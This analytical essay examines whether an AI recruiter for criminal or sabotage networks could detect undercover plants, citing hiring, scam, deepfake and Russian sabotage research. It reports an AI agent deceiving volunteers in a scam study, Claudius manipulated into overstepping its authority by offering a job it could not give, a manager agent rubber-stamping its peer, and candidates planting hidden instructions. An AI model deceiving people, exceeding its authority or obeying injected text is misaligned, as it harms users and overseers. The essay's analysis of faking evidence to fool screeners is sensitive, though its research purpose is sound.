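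In two field experiments reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, 2025), recruiters who had information from an AI interview chose candidates who did better in a final human interview. The pass rate was 17.5 percentage points higher in one comparison and 20 in another, with wide margins of error. Adding the AI's ratings to conventional information raised the accuracy index by 0.18 for junior candidates and by 0.08 for the others, so the AI interview helped most with candidates whose résumés contained the least information. This is encouraging, because an AI recruiter would meet many people with thin records. But the experiments measured whether a human interviewer approved of the candidate, and a good plant would usually be approved.

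### A week with an invented friend

The closest evidence on long written conversations comes from research on romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer spends weeks or months building an affectionate relationship by text, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent to do the relationship-building and compared it with people.

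The researchers told volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was actually the AI, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both used invented personas. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers in the analysis, 46% (roughly ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (roughly four) for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. One described the AI as a very good listener who was interested in everything they had to say.

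The sample was small, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the apps may explain some of the gap. The human partners also had much less practice than real scammers. Still, the result fits the hiring experiment, since people seem to talk readily to an AI that pays attention to them. A recruit who sends more messages gives the recruiter more to compare.

None of the volunteers was an impostor, so the study didn't test whether the AI could catch one. It does bear on whether people can catch an impostor, because the volunteers were in a recruiter's position and spent a week talking to somebody who didn't exist. Some had doubts, and the AI made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name and introducing itself a second time. It apologised for being forgetful, and they believed it. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified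 which. The AI had contradicted itself, as the argument from patience predicts, but the volunteers had explained the contradictions away. Unlike a recruiter, they had no reason to be on their guard.

The forgotten name also casts doubt on the claim that an AI remembers everything. The agent worked from the latest messages and a summary of each earlier day, so it lost any detail the summaries left out, even though the full log still existed. Newer models can read far more text at once, but an AI that talks to thousands of people for months would still have to either pay to reread everything or rely on notes.

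Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, and their accounts show how humans achieve the same scale. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff, or roughly 260 people, did the early contact and trust-building. Such workers often manage dozens of conversations each, so the division could have kept up thousands. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT daily. Operators routinely pasted a victim's messages into it and asked for a reply, so human handlers already have some of the advantage of an AI's memory.

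Insiders said a fully automated system would still have cost more than trafficked labour at the time. But every worker in the human operations was a potential witness, and 145 insiders described the business to the researchers. An AI recruiter that replaced 260 staff with copies of itself would leave researchers no former employees to interview.

### Plants are paid to wait

Long conversations may put off genuine recruits more than undercover officers, because officers are paid for their time while recruits have to fit the conversation around their lives. People drop out of even short processes. In the experiments described by Aka, 75% of the invited candidates didn't complete the AI interview. In the romance study, ten of 32 volunteers left during the week, mostly because it took too much time or they lost interest.

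Suppose the AI makes its candidates talk for months, and three-quarters of the genuine ones drop out while every plant stays. Of the original 1,000 candidates, 245 genuine recruits and 20 plants would remain, raising the share of plants from 2% to 7.5% before the AI had rejected anybody. The AI could still end up better off if its count of contradictions worked as well as in the example above, but if the count didn't work, the long wait would have left it worse off.

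A police force could also use a language model to help keep a cover story consistent, a possibility the argument from patience leaves out. *The Digital Case Officer* proposes something similar, in which one AI runs several invented personas, including a smuggler in a counter-narcotics operation, and never loses track of a cover story. Gressel and colleagues showed that an AI could keep up such a persona for a week, mistakes included. If this kind of help cut a plant's contradictions from 3% a day to the 1% rate of genuine recruits, counting them would not help the AI recruiter identify the plant, however long it waited.

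Long contact also leaves investigators a record. If 20 plants each talked to the AI for 300 days, investigators would have 6,000 days of its conversation. They could compare its questions across plants and learn what it looks for, what it is recruiting people to do and perhaps that it is a machine. The volunteers in the romance study recognised the AI easily once they knew to look for one, and investigators would be looking from the start. A human handler leaves a record too, but he can limit it by keeping his conversations short and few. Doing so would give up the advantages that patience is supposed to bring.

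### Talking the AI round

A long conversation also gives the candidate time to influence the recruiter. The best-known public test of how easily people can do this to an AI is *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and Andon Labs, which later ran the café and the San Francisco shop, let a version of Claude manage a snack business in Anthropic's office. Staff called the shopkeeper Claudius and enjoyed trying to trick it.

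In the first phase, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, customers talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Claudius also claimed for a while to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business because Claudius made too many mistakes.

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius also got better research tools and software for tracking customers and suppliers, and Anthropic made it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic counted the procedures among the most effective changes, and a recruiter could similarly require an AI to check certain facts before accepting anybody.

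But Claudius was still easy to fool about people. During a vote on a name for its new AI manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed the claim. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that Mihir was the chief executive. The people running the experiment had to step in.

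Another incident came close to recruitment. An employee told Claudius that several people had taken items without paying. Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and was negotiating an hourly wage until someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire. It had offered a position of trust based only on an unverified story. A plant who reported a threat to the recruiter to appear loyal would be hoping for much the same reaction.

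Anthropic suspects that many of these errors came from training the model to be helpful, so that it made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation in either phase, and the models date from 2025, so a newer model built to resist manipulation might do considerably better. Telling a model to be suspicious isn't an obvious fix, because the instructions in the previous section that made models catch more lies also made them doubt more true statements.

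There is also some evidence that models become easier to influence as a conversation goes on. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models from different companies debate safety questions and moral dilemmas on which models tend to disagree, and asked for their views before and after. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated views had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a view, and those choices shifted in about 40% of cases for both models. When one model set out to persuade the other, most of the change in stated views came in the early rounds, while the change in behaviour kept growing as the conversation got longer.

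The persuaders in that study were other AIs, and the arguments were about ethics. Deciding whether to trust a particular person might be different, and a model that changes its mind after a good argument isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the finding suggests that months of contact could help the plant. Candidates may also submit text with hidden instructions that the AI follows as if they came from its operator.

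Unlike a lonely human handler, the AI can give the transcript to a fresh copy of itself that has never spoken to the candidate and ask for a second opinion. How much this protects it depends on whether the fresh copy makes the same mistakes.

### The same blind spot in every copy

Suppose a police force sends five plants of the same type to five screeners, and each screener misses 20% of such plants. If the screeners' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one plant gets through is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, and the chance that all five do is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. Now suppose that the screeners are copies of one model, and that a given type of plant fools either every copy or none.

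| Five plants of one type | Screeners err independently | Every copy shares one blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| No plant gets through | 33% | 80% |
| At least one gets through | 67% | 20% |
| All five get through | 0.03% | 20% |
| Average number who get through | 1 | 1 |

The average is the same, so measuring each screener's accuracy would show no difference. The shared blind spot is better for a recruiter whom a single plant can ruin, because 80% of the time no plant gets through. It is worse for a recruiter who could survive one plant but not five, or who lets accepted recruits vouch for newcomers.

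The table describes only a first attempt, and a shared blind spot is an advantage only until somebody discovers it. Investigators who find a type of plant that works will use it again. The next plant of that type would still have only a 20% chance against independent screeners, but he and everyone after him would be almost certain to get past copies with a shared blind spot. Investigators could also try different approaches until one worked. If each had a 20% chance of hitting a blind spot, five different approaches would have a 67% chance of finding at least one.

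Real copies probably fall between the two cases. A model can give different answers to the same question, and each copy would have had a different conversation. But Project Vend provided a small example of shared mistakes. Its AI manager, Seymour Cash, was supposed to enforce discipline on Claudius, the AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Neither saw a problem with a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids. Anthropic attributed the shared blind spots to the agents having the same underlying model. Another agent with a clearly separate job, designing merchandise, was more successful.

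Using a model from another company would help less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Screening has only one wrong answer for each candidate, so the paper's résumé test is more relevant. In that test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers measured the models' errors against human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. More accurate models tended to share more errors. Some of the correlation may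 come from mistakes in the human ratings, which would count as errors for every model.

If misses in screening had the same correlation, which is only a guess, the effect would be large. One model that misses 20% of plants lets through 20 in 100. A second model with independent errors would cut that to 4 in 100. With a correlation of 0.65, both models would miss

$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.65 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.144,$$

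or about 14 in 100. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A fresh copy that reads the transcript could undo some of the influence of a long conversation, but it would probably share any misunderstanding that the first copy started with.

In ordinary hiring, it is an advantage that copies of an AI recruiter behave alike. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) argue that the AI's interviews were more useful partly because they varied less than those of many different human recruiters. The applicants in that study weren't trying to discover how the interviewer worked, but a police force would be, and it would find a consistent interviewer easier to figure out.

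### Quotas, loneliness and greed

Human recruiters also share errors, since they learn from the same colleagues and manuals. The scam compounds train newcomers with standard scripts. But people differ in what tempts them, and a plant who knows how to win over one handler may fail with the next.

Pressure to fill quotas is the weakness with the best evidence. According to Gressel and colleagues, scam workers face strict targets and threats of violence if they miss them, and fees for basic amenities trap them in debt. The workers drop victims who seem poor or sceptical and keep those who reply often. A handler recruiting under similar pressure has good reason to accept a friendly, reliable candidate, and a plant would try to appear that way. The researchers used undercover contact on Telegram to help identify more than 500 suspected sites, so some people connected with the trade were presumably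 talking to a plant.

The evidence about loneliness and greed comes from scam victims. Scammers look for lonely people, who are easier to manipulate, and offer them apparent profits after gaining their trust. A handler who works alone for months could become attached to a recruit in the same way, or accept money from him. Intelligence officers recruit people through money, ideology, coercion and ego (MICE), and a rival service could use any of the four on a recruiter.

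An AI has no debts and no family to threaten, so most of that list is hard to use against it, but it can have a quota. Seymour Cash had a special tool for setting Claudius weekly sales targets, and an AI recruiter told to fill 100 posts by Friday would also have a reason to overlook a contradiction. A plant could exploit its wish to be helpful as he might exploit a human handler's loneliness. He wouldn't need to find out which handler was vulnerable, because every copy would have had the same training.

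## Documents, videos and results a recruit can fake

A recruiter who doesn't trust conversation can ask for evidence such as a photograph of a passport, a video from the street where the recruit says he lives, or a picture of the finished job. Anyone who works only through a screen depends on such evidence, because the records they find themselves may cover the recruit's past but seldom show where he is today or whether he did last night's errand. But the recruit chooses what to send and can fake it.

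A recruit can offer three kinds of evidence. Proof of identity, usually a scan of an official document, connects him to a name. Proof of presence, such as a video of a particular place or a parcel that reaches him at an address, shows that he is where he claims to be. Proof of a completed task shows that he did the job, and on an open marketplace it may be only a screenshot.

An informant can truthfully prove who he is and where he is, but a completed task can reveal more. Police officers and journalists generally may not set fire to things, so committing a serious crime is strong evidence of a recruit's loyalty. A recruiter standing nearby would see the crime, but a remote one sees only a video, and faking that may be much easier than committing the crime.

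### How Telegram recruiters treated invented applicants

In July 2024, journalists from five news organisations, including the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), invented Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who worked part-time as a land surveyor and wanted extra money. According to OCCRP's *Make a Molotov Cocktail* (2024), the team didn't know how closely a recruiter would question Ivanov. They gave him a family, a home town and hobbies, opened an account in his name on the Russian social network VKontakte and faked a scan of an identity document. One of them then wrote to Privet Bot, a Telegram account that had advertised for people willing to act against Ukraine's Western allies.

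Automatic menus asked for Ivanov's language and country, and then a person seems to have taken over. The recruiter asked whether Ivanov was alone and requested his name, date and place of birth, current location and proof of identity. Ivanov sent the fake scan. The remaining questions were about his military experience and whether he had ever killed anyone or committed a crime. OCCRP describes no attempt to check the scan or test the life story.

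In the same short chat, the recruiter offered $10,000 a mission and a choice of crimes that included burning military vehicles and murder. He wanted Ivanov to start with a practice run and send a video of it. When Ivanov asked for the address of a fuel depot, the recruiter told him to suggest his own targets. A plant who got this far would have learned what the recruiter wanted and what he paid, but no specific target.

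Vot Tak, a Russian-language news outlet based in Poland, published a larger test in July 2026. Its reporters answered Telegram advertisements for easy part-time work. According to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries*, recruiters offered them money for arson or intelligence-gathering in Lithuania, Poland, Latvia and the Czech Republic. LRT's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia's sabotage network* (2026), a shortened English version of the investigation, describes a recruiter calling himself Sasha who admitted in his first message that the work was illegal. The reporter claimed to be a Ukrainian living in Lithuania, near a NATO training ground. Sasha asked him to film the site and a few days later offered him $1,500 to burn a NATO vehicle.

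LRT mentions no request for documents, and Sasha apparently took the reporter's word for where he lived. A recruiter in Poland apparently did the same. According to The Insider, when a reporter claimed to be in Wrocław, the recruiter replied that the work could be done there too and listed possible targets.

Sasha had little time to check anything. He told the reporter that he spent 18 hours a day at his computer and received 100 to 150 messages, while also dealing with people who already worked for him. Even if he had done nothing but handle messages, he would have had seven to eleven minutes for each. He may have invented this account of himself, just as the reporter invented one. Messages to an AI recruiter would not have to wait in a queue.

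Both tests found weak screening, but they don't show how well these handlers could screen if they tried. Recruiters in both cases promised payment only after the job, and Sasha's network wanted a video first, so they wasted only a few messages on a useless candidate. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security think tank, told OCCRP that this was "trash fishing", with low success rates and minimal costs. Under the rule in the first section, a recruiter who loses almost nothing to each plant should hardly screen at all. Privet Bot's operator may also have had doubts about Ivanov and carried on anyway. Published results also favour journalists who got through, because a reporter whom recruiters ignored would have had much less to publish.

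Some handlers were even more careless. Another of Vot Tak's contacts offered a stranger $3,000 for an arson attack on an office in Riga. Before the stranger had done anything, the handler had sent photographs and a video of the office, then named the Ukrainian community organisation that used it.

A reporter also got into a group that vetted recruits more carefully. EBU's *Playing With Fire*, an investigation by European public broadcasters, describes how a journalist from the Belgian broadcaster VRT posed as a Russian sympathiser and joined a pro-Russian hacking group on Telegram. The group interviewed him several times about his views on Russia and waited several months before giving him a mission, putting up ten stickers in Brussels for the equivalent of $50. It sent the stickers by post, which confirmed that he could receive a parcel, but the interviews tested his opinions, which a journalist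 can fake. The investigation also describes a private chat in which members discussed their next targets and one asked for help hacking a Lithuanian company that maintains water treatment plants.

### The staged death of Denis Kapustin

Neither OCCRP's nor Vot Tak's reporters sent in a film of a completed crime, so their tests don't show whether the handlers could have recognised a false one. The case of Denis Kapustin is relevant to that question. He commands the Russian Volunteer Corps, a far-right unit of Russians who fight for Ukraine. In late December 2025 the corps announced that he had died on a combat mission. On 1 January 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, presented him alive. According to Kyiv Independent's *Welcome back to life* (2026), the agency said that Russian intelligence had put a $500,000 bounty on Kapustin and that HUR had faked his death and collected the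 money.

The evidence for the killing was a film, which HUR released on 2 January. According to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's military intelligence faked the death of Denis Kapustin* (2026), it shows a drone hitting Kapustin's minibus shortly after he gets in, and later the bus in flames. In *Half a million dollars for a video*, ArmyInform, the Ukrainian defence ministry's news service, quotes HUR as saying that one strike drone flew into the minibus and another filmed it burning.

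Outsiders can confirm that the corps announced his death, that he later appeared alive and that the footage exists. The rest depends on HUR's word, including its claims that Russian services ordered the killing, received and believed the film, and paid $500,000 for it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals anti-Kremlin militia commander reported dead is still alive* cites the agency as its source for the plot and the payment. HUR had a wartime reason to make its enemy look foolish, and a Russian service that had lost the money would be unlikely to confirm it.

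If HUR's account is true, the case is more worrying for remote recruiters than the Telegram tests. The people who paid half a million dollars had strong reason to examine the evidence closely and a state's resources to do it. They also had a precedent, since the journalist Arkady Babchenko had faked his death in 2018 with the help of Ukraine's security service.

Closer study of the film might not have helped them. By HUR's account, real drones had struck a real minibus, so software that detects AI generation would probably have found nothing wrong. The reports of Kapustin's death seemed to confirm the film, but they came from the side that made it. An AI recruiter that searched the web in the last days of December would have found several news stories, all based on one false announcement.

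Paying for results also gives people a reason to fake them. Suppose a recruit cares only about the money. Let $w$ be the payment, $f$ the cost of making a fake and $q$ the chance that the recruiter accepts it. Faking pays whenever

$$q\,w > f.$$

A $500,000 payment would make a fake that cost $50,000 to stage (an invented figure) worth trying if it had more than a 10% chance of success. The median price on RentAHuman is $25, so a fake for an errand at that price must be almost free to be worthwhile. If a generated picture costs 10 cents, the recruiter would have to reject more than 99.6% of fakes to make them unprofitable. Raising the payment would only make more elaborate fakes worthwhile.

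These sums are for a fabricator who wants the pay. A plant's employer also gains if the plant is accepted, and it pays for the fake, so the recruiter would have to be even stricter.

### North Korean staff at Western companies

Legitimate Western companies that hire remote workers also get applicants who secretly serve a government. North Korea places skilled programmers in remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for the state. These cases show how ordinary human screening handles impostors who never have to appear in person.

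In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced action against several such schemes. It said the organisers of one had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The following month a court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for her part in another. The department said that scheme had used 68 stolen identities to deceive 309 US businesses and two foreign ones, and had brought in more than $17 million.

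Employers posted laptops to Chapman's house, believing their new employee lived there, and she kept the machines running while the workers used them from abroad. The workers therefore had a trusted person at the right address, which an AI recruiter lacks.

The security company KnowBe4 disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired one of these workers. It had interviewed him four times by video, checked his references and run a background check. The background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. His photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The company caught him when his work computer began loading malware.

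Proof of work would seldom have exposed people like him, because many did the jobs they were hired to do. An employer who treated good code as evidence of honesty would have repeated the CIA's mistake before the Khost attack, when a double agent's accurate intelligence made him look reliable.

These figures can't give a false acceptance rate because nobody has published how many such applicants the same companies turned away. Most of the employers weren't looking for impostors when they hired, and some have since tightened their checks. A recruiter for secret work would be more suspicious than a software company. But he could seldom use background-check firms as a legitimate employer can, and an applicant who refused to show a document could plausibly say he was afraid of the police.

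### Spotting generated pictures and video

People are poor at recognising generated media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of about 56%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was about 57% for video and 53% for still images. People are about as accurate, at 54%, when they judge whether somebody is lying. Many of the fakes in these studies are several years old, and image generators have improved a good deal since.

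Software does much better in the laboratory, but its scores fall on unfamiliar material, as they do for programs that detect lies in text. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media and elsewhere in 2024. Their scores on the accuracy index from the first section were 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A detector that had scored close to 1.0 would then be near 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

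An AI recruiter could run a fake-detection tool on every file candidates send and compare each picture with the others it had received. A human handler could buy the same tools, so the AI would have the biggest advantage over people like Sasha who check nothing.

Plausible fakes have become easier to make. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report that found scammers posing as law firms and using ChatGPT to fabricate credentials. Another operation published articles under the name of an invented academic. Established online accounts are also cheap to buy. A man buying old Telegram accounts for the recruitment network told Vot Tak that he paid no more than $20 for one at least ten years old, according to OKO.press' *Podpalacze Europy. Jak sieć rosyjskich werbowników wyszła poza granice Ukrainy*, a longer Polish version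 of the investigation. An account's age is therefore weak evidence about the person behind it.

Even a good detector would help less than its accuracy suggests. In the running example of 980 genuine recruits and 20 plants, suppose half the plants send a generated identity document. A detector that catches 90% of these documents and wrongly flags 2% of real ones would stop 9 of the 20 plants and turn away about 20 genuine recruits. That is roughly two genuine recruits for each plant stopped, compared with six for the first section's imaginary screener.

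That assumes genuine recruits send real documents. If one in ten sent a generated document to hide his name, the detector would turn away about 106 genuine recruits, or 12 for each plant caught. It would still miss the other ten plants, who might be informants with their own passports or officers whose government had issued them real documents in a false name.

Staged scenes and stolen identities also get past a detector, because nothing in the picture has to be artificial. Detectors target the fakes that have become cheapest to make, but a plant backed by a police force or an intelligence service can afford more expensive ones.

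### When the plant is software

Police already use generated media to pose as other people. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes an officer near Detroit who put an AI-generated picture of a teenager on a dating app and wrote the messages herself. Officers arrested a man when he arrived to meet the boy. Cole also describes a Connecticut case in which an officer used software to look 14 in videos. These cases are weak evidence about a wary recruiter, because both suspects wanted to believe what they saw.

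Other police departments have paid for personas that also hold conversations. Most accounts of this go back to 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, published in April 2025 with support from WIRED. The article drew on contracts and internal documents from dozens of public records requests. It reported that police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, a product sold by the New York company Massive Blue. Overwatch provides AI-generated personas that exchange messages with suspects and collect intelligence on them. The intended targets included suspected traffickers, political activists and "college protesters".

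Pinal County, Arizona, agreed to pay $360,000 for a service that included up to 50 personas, according to Liberty Nation, a commentary site that quotes WIRED's version of the story. KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) described a company offering AI personas to police departments across the country, so at least the sales effort now reaches well beyond the border.

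It is unclear whether the personas work. 404 Media called the technology unproven and knew of no arrests from it as of summer 2024. According to Criminal Legal News, Massive Blue wouldn't say how many arrests it had contributed to, and its founder argued that disclosing proprietary information could endanger investigations and victims. None of this reporting describes a persona that applied to a recruiter for secret work.

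If police did aim them at such recruiters, the share of plants among candidates could rise quickly, because a persona costs far less than an officer's time. If the 50 personas in one county's contract joined the 1,000 candidates in the running example, that share would rise from 2% to 6.7%. If the imaginary screener caught personas as often as it catches human plants, 14 plants would get through instead of 4. A network of 100 recruits would then have a 79% chance of containing at least one plant, up from 36%.

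The recruiter would turn away only 1.75 genuine recruits for each plant it caught, so strict screening would be worthwhile more often. A persona has no body, so it can't collect a parcel or put up a sticker. A recruiter who wanted proof of a physical task would screen out all 50 personas unless police sent an officer to do each job or faked the results. A generated picture of a sticker on a wall is presumably one of the easier fakes, so how many personas remained would depend on the quality of the proof.

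### Someone on the spot

The Saudi branch of al-Qaeda had little need for photographs because its recruits lived with the group, and other members could see who they were, where they were and what they did. A criminal gang that sends two trusted members with a newcomer has much the same advantage. An impostor would have to take part in the crime or refuse in front of witnesses, and a generated video would not help him.

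Remote handlers can get part of this benefit if they have people locally. Somebody had filmed the office in Riga before Vot Tak's reporter heard about it, and a local contact could have walked past afterwards to see whether it had burned. An AI recruiter would have to hire a passer-by, who would bring the same risks as any paid observer. Even so, two reports from people who don't know each other are harder to fake than one, as long as the police don't control both.

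A recruiter can check some tasks without relying on the recruit's own evidence. An AI can read about a large fire in the local news as easily as a human can, and it can find out whether a parcel reached the next person in the chain. But a recruit who delivered the parcel may still be an undercover officer, since his superiors may allow him to carry it. The tasks an officer could not do are mostly serious crimes, which are also the ones police would work hardest to fake.

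Having people in the country doesn't guarantee that a recruiter can detect a fake either. HUR said that it staged Kapustin's death partly to expose a Russian agent network, so by its account Russia had agents in Ukraine. They would have needed access to a combat zone in Zaporizhzhia to check the wreck, and the people who had made the film controlled that access.

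## Recruits who know too little to betray much

Convincing lies and faked evidence matter less when a plant can learn little. If every helper does one small job and knows nothing of the others, a plant can report only that job. An AI recruiter could then take on almost anyone and skip the screening, which it may be bad at. According to Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025), the terrorism expert Hans Jakob Schindler said that handlers hire Russia's agents in Germany for a single purpose, so the agents understand little of Russia's intelligence structures.

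The imaginary screener in the first section was worth using only if one plant did more than 6.1 times as much harm as a genuine recruit did good. Suppose that a plant who knows about a single errand does as much harm as losing five genuine recruits. By stopping 16 plants, the screener then prevents harm equal to losing 80 genuine recruits, but it turns away 98, so the recruiter would do better to take everyone.

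That calculation assumes there is work for every genuine candidate. When 29 people apply for one errand, a quick check could be worthwhile even if each plant would cause only a small loss. Keeping helpers ignorant then makes screening less necessary, but it doesn't make screening harmful.

### Helpers who don't know what they are doing

A disposable recruit usually knows that the work is illicit, while an unwitting helper may think it is an ordinary job. Some people are a mix of the two, such as the three young men who burned a warehouse in east London in March 2024. They knew they were committing arson, but British investigators concluded that they did not know they were working for Russia, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026).

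The best-known case of recruits claiming ignorance is the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon after. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said that they thought they were acting in a prank show and that they had been paid for similar pranks on strangers in the preceding weeks. Malaysian police didn't believe them. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in 2019, and Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, so no court decided whether their account was true. Police arrested both women within three days, but four North Korean suspects had left Malaysia on the day of the killing.

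If the women's account is true, their recruiters could not have tested their loyalty, because asking whether they could keep a secret would have revealed that there was one. But a plant would have known as little as the women did. A journalist who took the job would have spent weeks playing harmless tricks on strangers, with nothing to report until the day of the killing.

Police have little reason to send officers to apply for work as prank actors, so plants are presumably very rare among unwitting helpers. The main risk to the recruiter is that genuine helpers will go to the police once they understand what they are part of, since they owe the recruiter nothing and may not have knowingly committed a crime.

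Weiss and Kopaleishvili (2025), in *Revealed*, describe a helper who came close to that point. In July 2024 parcels caught fire in courier networks at Leipzig, near Warsaw and in Birmingham, in a plot they attribute to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. About a dozen people had moved the parcels around Europe, some without knowing what was inside. Vasily Kovacs, a 62-year-old Ukrainian living in Latvia, wondered why anyone needed so many couriers for something that could go by post, but he carried on because his son's godfather had asked him. A relative says Kovacs thought he was carrying neck massage pillows. His ignorance is also unproven. Lithuanian prosecutors have charged him with belonging to a terrorist group, which he denies, and police found a pistol at his home with its serial number scraped off.

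An AI recruiter has no such friendships to call on when a helper starts to have doubts. Other people go to the authorities before doing anything. Ukraine's National Police say that 260 children contacted them on their own initiative after Russian recruiters approached them, and that these reports helped prevent attacks (Euromaidan Press, *From “easy money” to murder*, 2026). Screening for plants would not have removed those children, since they weren't plants when the recruiters wrote to them.

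### Russia's hired saboteurs

The main evidence on disposable recruits comes from the sabotage campaign in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, which Western and Ukrainian officials attribute to Russia, though Moscow denies it. According to CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), Soviet and later Russian services had long relied on highly trained operatives and carefully chosen targets, and the shift towards quantity became unmistakable with the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

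The Insider reports that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, has documented more than 1,400 crimes commissioned by Russia since 2023, about 800 of them in 2025. Vot Tak also went through the rulings that Ukraine's courts issued in 2026. Telegram came up as the recruiting channel in 19 of the 25 convictions for sabotage that it found, and 14 of the 22 terrorism verdicts involved Telegram too.

Ukrainian police figures give some idea of how often these recruits fail. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian operatives used Ukrainian recruits for nine terrorist attacks in 2024 and 61 in 2025, and that police stopped 27 of the 61 during preparation. By mid-August 2026 the authorities had registered 31 terrorist attacks for the year, solved 80% of them, and prevented 14 more. These figures may overstate how often recruits fail, because police in wartime have reasons to report success and can't count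 the recruits they never noticed.

The evidence from outside Ukraine is less complete. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, updates a dataset that ICCT keeps with the think tank GLOBSEC. The dataset covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people involved in them. About 95% of those people had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence, and money was their most important motive. But researchers mostly learn about people whom the police have identified, so the dataset can't show what share got away. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and investigators there rarely identify the perpetrators, though some of the attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia.

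No published figure seems to exist for how often investigators reach the handler. Individual cases suggest that they sometimes learn his name but seldom arrest him. Slidstvo.Info's *In Ukraine, Contract Saboteurs Fuel Propaganda About a Pro-Moscow Resistance* describes two Moldovans who travelled to central Ukraine in April 2025 and set fire to a railway equipment cabinet for about $300 between them. The authorities caught both within 48 hours, and a court sentenced them to ten years each in February 2026. Investigators could not identify the handler and believe his Telegram name is an alias.

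Other investigations identified the people directing the recruits. After detaining two recruits in February 2025, the SBU named the GRU officer who, according to its press service, directed them. Ukrinform's *SBU exposes three Russian agents planning railway sabotage in Ukraine* describes a plot in which the recruit is in custody, while the two men above him have been charged in their absence and remain in Crimea. The handler in the parcel plot called himself Jarik Deppa on Telegram. Weiss and Kopaleishvili identified him as Yaroslav Mikhailov, a Russian convicted of smuggling who was hiding in Azerbaijan.

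Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, found a similar pattern among 145 recruits. The networks were highly hierarchical, and each person knew only his own part. Intelligence officers worked through handlers and intermediaries to preserve deniability, but their inconsistent security sometimes exposed direct links to the Russian services. The arrangement evidently protects the officers far better than the recruits.

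Russia can accept this because even a failed attack is useful to it. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* summarises a workshop that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held in Warsaw in November 2025 with police, researchers and journalists. Participants stressed that unsuccessful actions still spread fear, use up police time and reveal how quickly a country responds. Some had posed as recruits and, like the journalists on Telegram, found that nobody verified their details. If police news of an arson foiled by a plant still frightens people, the loss per plant may be well below the value of five recruits, and the lack of screening makes sense.

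### What one job reveals

Even a plant with a single errand knows the target, usually the date, and how the pay arrives. He may learn a good deal before doing anything. Meduza's *‘We need eyes and ears’* describes how a Novaya Gazeta Europe journalist, posing as a volunteer, learned that the people running a Telegram bot wanted to know about troops near the Belarusian border and where Ukrainian specialists were training. The operator said that he and his colleagues served in Russia's Airborne Forces. A Crimean enlistment official, whom the journalist had identified as the person spreading the advertisement, confirmed that they were Russian military.

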